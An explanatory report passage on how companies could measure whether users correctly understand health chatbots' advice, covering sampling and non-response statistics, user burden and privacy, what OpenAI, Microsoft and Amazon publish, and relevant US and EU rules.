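Most health questions are much less dangerous than the one about methotrexate, so a simple random sample would include few of the conversations that matter most. The company can invite more people from high-risk conversations and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 500 of a month's 10,000 health conversations are about medicines that can kill if people misuse them. The company invites all 500 of those users and a random 500 from the other 9,500 conversations. If everyone answers, and 70% of the high-risk group and 90% of the other group understood their advice, the plain average is 80%. Weighting each group by its share of the month's conversations gives 89%. The company can report 89% for the service as a whole, but it needs to improve understanding in the high-risk group.

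Researchers studying a service already in use first have to find the health conversations. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an early test of a separate space for health questions. Among people with access to that space, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, for example while someone was planning meals, so a sample drawn only from the health space would have missed most of them.

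Letting a model choose which users to check is risky because it may overlook people with low literacy. In *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance* (Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista, 2026), four models wrote advice for readers with different levels of literacy and then classified their own replies. They often labelled the replies for low-literacy readers as "normal". This is only indirect evidence, since the models classified their own text rather than users' messages, but it is a good reason to choose some conversations at random.

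One or two questions are enough for each person. For the schedule, the chatbot could ask "What will you take tomorrow morning?" A chat has no clear end because people close the app when they are done, so the chatbot may have to ask when the user comes back. The 2016 version of the FDA's guidance on testing medical devices with users recommends open-ended, neutral questions about warnings, because behaviour rarely shows whether people understood them. It also recommends a gap between training and testing, from an hour to a day or more, and the fever warning needs a longer gap.

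The company then links each answer to the stored reply and to the model version that wrote it. It can check the reply to see whether a person misunderstood a warning or the reply didn't include one.

Someone also has to correct dangerous answers straight away. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), about 7 in 10 health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, when the user's own pharmacist may be unavailable. A company that asks these questions at those times therefore needs someone on duty to deal with the answers.

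### Usage figures, ratings and complaints

Companies already collect several cheaper signals:

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage figures | How many people ask, and what about | Whether anyone understood the reply |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Whether the people who rated a reply liked it | Users who are confident and wrong |
| Complaints | Problems that users noticed | Mistakes that users didn't notice |
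| Surveys of what people did | Whether people say they followed the advice | Whether they followed it correctly |

Usage can grow whether or not people understand the advice. OpenAI counted more than 230 million weekly health users in June 2026 and more than 300 million in July. Usage data are more helpful for deciding which topics to test than for measuring understanding. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft analysed more than 500,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot and found that nearly one in five involved someone's own symptoms or condition.

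Ratings have the same weakness as other measures of perceived understanding. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, in which nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. When almost everyone is satisfied, ratings do little to distinguish clear replies from confusing ones.

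Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. But the FDA warns that someone who has made several errors with a device may not have noticed them and may have no complaints. A patient who falls ill from taking methotrexate daily may blame the drug or the arthritis and never think of the chatbot.

Asking people what they did gets closer to the outcome that matters. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), 63 people had used chatbots for health information, of whom 30 reported following the advice and 12 reported cross-checking it. But Imran, who misunderstood the advice, would sincerely report following it while taking an overdose.

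### When most users don't answer

Suppose the company invites 10,000 readers of the methotrexate reply to answer a question about the schedule. Of these, 1,200 (12%) answer, and 960 of them (80%) are right. The other 8,800, like chatbot users who write nothing back, could all have understood or all have misunderstood, so the share of invited readers who understood is between 9.6% and 97.6%.

> lowest possible share = response rate × share right
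>
> highest possible share = response rate × share right + (1 − response rate)

Inviting more people doesn't help if most of them still don't answer. A service with 300 million weekly health users could invite one in 10,000 of them, which is 30,000 people, and get 3,600 answers at the same 12% response rate. If 80% of those who answered had understood, the usual margin of error would be only about 1.3 percentage points either side, but it wouldn't account for differences between people who answer and people who don't. Because the other 26,400 people's understanding is unknown, the share of all invited users who understood could still be anywhere from about 10% to 98%.

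The true figure is probably not close to either extreme. It could be below 80% if careful readers are more willing to answer questions, or above 80% if people who feel unsure are more willing to answer because they want to check their understanding. The company can find out more in three ways.

**Random incentives.** The company offers £5 to a random half of the people it invites. Suppose 12% of those offered nothing answer and 80% of them are right, while 40% of those offered £5 answer and 72% are right. The paid half alone narrows the possible share of all invited users who would be right to between 29% and 89%. If everyone who would answer for nothing would also answer for £5, the payment brought in another 28% of those invited, and about 69% of these extra people were right. More reluctant users therefore seem to understand less, so 80% is probably too high for all invited users. However,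 some people may type anything to get the money, which would also lower the score.

**Follow-up of a subsample.** The company randomly picks 200 of the 8,800 people who didn't answer and tries hard to reach them, by phone if they have agreed to calls, instead of sending reminders to all 8,800. Suppose 140 answer, 84 of them correctly. The share of the 200 who understood is then between 42%, if none of the other 60 did, and 72%, if all of them did. Applying these figures to the 8,800 and adding the 960 known correct answers gives a range of 47% to 73% for all invited users. Because 200 people is a small sample, a cautious range would be about 41% to 78%.

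That range is still wide, but it may be enough for a decision. If the pass mark is 85%, the reply has failed no matter how the people who couldn't be reached would have answered.

The company has stored conversations for everyone it invited, including those who didn't answer, so it can compare the people who answered with the whole group. Suppose 60% of the people who answered had asked the chatbot a follow-up question, compared with 30% of everyone invited. Suppose also that, among the people who answered, 90% of those who had asked a follow-up question were right, compared with 65% of those who hadn't. Weighting the answers to match the share of all invited users who asked a follow-up question lowers the estimated percentage who are right from 80% to 72.5%.

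This method is the cheapest and weakest of the three. It assumes that, among people who asked no follow-up question, those who answered the company understood as well as those who didn't answer. The logs can't confirm this, and without the assumption the range is still 10% to 98%.

### What the questions cost users

The answers are health data. Linked to the log, they record a person's illness and medicines, and what the person got wrong about them. Microsoft's *Copilot Health* says the company doesn't train AI on conversations in the service of that name, but users can't tell from this whether staff may study how well they understood the advice. The company should ask for separate permission, store only what it needs to mark the answer, and delete the rest. Some people will refuse, which adds to the non-response. A follow-up message shouldn't name the drug, because someone else may see the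 phone.

Many users will be ill or frightened, and a quiz would burden them. In an emergency, it could also delay a call for an ambulance. It would be safer to exempt anyone who reports a serious symptom, however the chatbot rates it, because the chatbot may not recognise an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health underrated about half of the emergencies in a set of written cases. For example, it advised a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Because the exemption would leave out people in emergencies, the company would need to test whether people understand emergency advice before release, by asking them to imagine having an emergency.

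Questions can also change what they are meant to measure. If the chatbot asks Imran what he will take tomorrow, he may scroll up, reread the reply and notice his mistake. That helps Imran, but he no longer represents users who weren't asked. To measure this effect, the company could question a random half of a group straight after the chat and everyone a week later. If 78% of the half questioned early and 70% of the other half answered correctly a week later, the early question probably added about 8 percentage points, as long as similar people answered in both halves.

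### Routine checks or testing only before release

Testing only before release has several advantages. Researchers can pay participants, control what they read and get answers from most of them, without bothering anyone who is ill. Testing early also finds mistakes before they hurt anybody, whereas a live check finds them among people who already have the tablets. For devices, the FDA doesn't allow a manufacturer to release a product with a design flaw that might cause harm and that it could remove, even if it promises to fix the flaw in a later version.

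Pre-release tests can't cover every question users will ask, and they go out of date when the model changes. Live checks can also place very little burden on each user. If a service invites one in 10,000 of its users each week, someone who uses it every week can expect an invitation about once in 190 years. High-risk topics would need a higher rate, but a topic like methotrexate would add few invitations because few people ask about it.

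Non-response makes live checks a poor way to decide whether a reply meets a pass mark, unless the company follows up a subsample. They are better for detecting changes. Suppose that normally 1% of respondents say they plan to take methotrexate daily, and this rises to 4% in the week after an update, with the same response rate and the same kinds of users. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for all users, but the company should check what the new model writes about methotrexate. It is probably best to apply pass marks in tests before release, and to run small live checks on the few topics where a misunderstanding could kill someone.

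### What the main providers publish

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to have published any figure for how many users correctly understood their chatbots' health advice. They may have tested this privately. Their published material is mostly about the quality of the replies, along with usage figures and praise from users.

OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. Physicians also tested the health features before the July launch. The closest thing to evidence about comprehension in OpenAI's announcement is a testimonial from a user who felt "less lost in my own health history", which describes only one person's perceived understanding.

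Amazon evaluates every conversation with its Health AI assistant, mostly with software, and passes a fraction to clinicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*. Before launch, its clinical team tested the assistant on artificial conversations. Andrew Diamond, chief medical officer of Amazon's One Medical clinics, said that members were "loving the experience" and predicted that patients would arrive at appointments already understanding their test results, but he cited no test of whether they do. Amazon is unusually well placed to run such a test because its assistant can connect users to One Medical clinicians, who could ask them what they had understood.

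Microsoft consulted patient groups and more than 250 physicians about Copilot Health, and thousands of people helped to build and test it. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) promise that new AI features will go through "rigorous clinical evaluations" before release. One of the design aims listed in Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* is to give explanations that help users act. None of these accounts includes results on how well users understood the advice.

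All three companies have most of what they would need to measure understanding. OpenAI already monitors live health conversations for factual errors, so it could use similar software to choose conversations in which to ask users what they will do next.

### What US and EU rules require

No rule in the United States or the European Union appears to require a general health chatbot to measure whether users understand its advice.

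In the United States, much depends on whether the chatbot is a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for clinicians falls outside the definition. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers falls inside it, according to a summary by the CITI Program, a training organisation, though the FDA can choose not to enforce the device rules. Providers say that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that such disclaimers shouldn't settle the matter, because the FDA can also consider how a product works and how people use it. This argument is reasonable, but it is a case for changing what the FDA does, since the article itself describes ChatGPT Health as unregulated.

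If the FDA treated a chatbot as a device, the manufacturer might have to test it on users. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) explains when the agency expects to see the results, which depends on whether a user's mistake could cause serious harm and on how complex and familiar the device is. For example, a simple blood lancet needs no new test data. For devices that do need testing, the 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If 10% of users make a particular mistake, there is about a 21% chance that nobody in a test of 15 people will make it. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that a revision in August left the core expectations unchanged.

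These rules would also be awkward to apply to updates. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer that improves the algorithm in its lesion-detection software needs only a short statement, because users see the same interface. A new chatbot model may keep the same buttons but change every sentence that users read.

Other American measures deal with different problems. In November 2025, FDA advisers discussed a hypothetical therapy chatbot for depression and made recommendations on evidence before release, monitoring afterwards and labelling, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The recommendations are not binding. A California law stops AI systems from acting as licensed health professionals and restricts marketing that suggests clinical expertise (Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, 2026).

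In the European Union, a company that sells methotrexate has to consult patients about its leaflet, but a company whose chatbot paraphrases the leaflet has no equivalent duty. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A company can meet this requirement without learning anything about what users understood.

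The Act's stricter duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes mainly provided more time. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use, so a chatbot that only answers health questions may not be covered even after those dates. A chatbot that counts as a medical device would also have to meet the EU's device rules. The Commission plans to reform those rules, and the European Parliament's public health committee has proposed changes to the plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.
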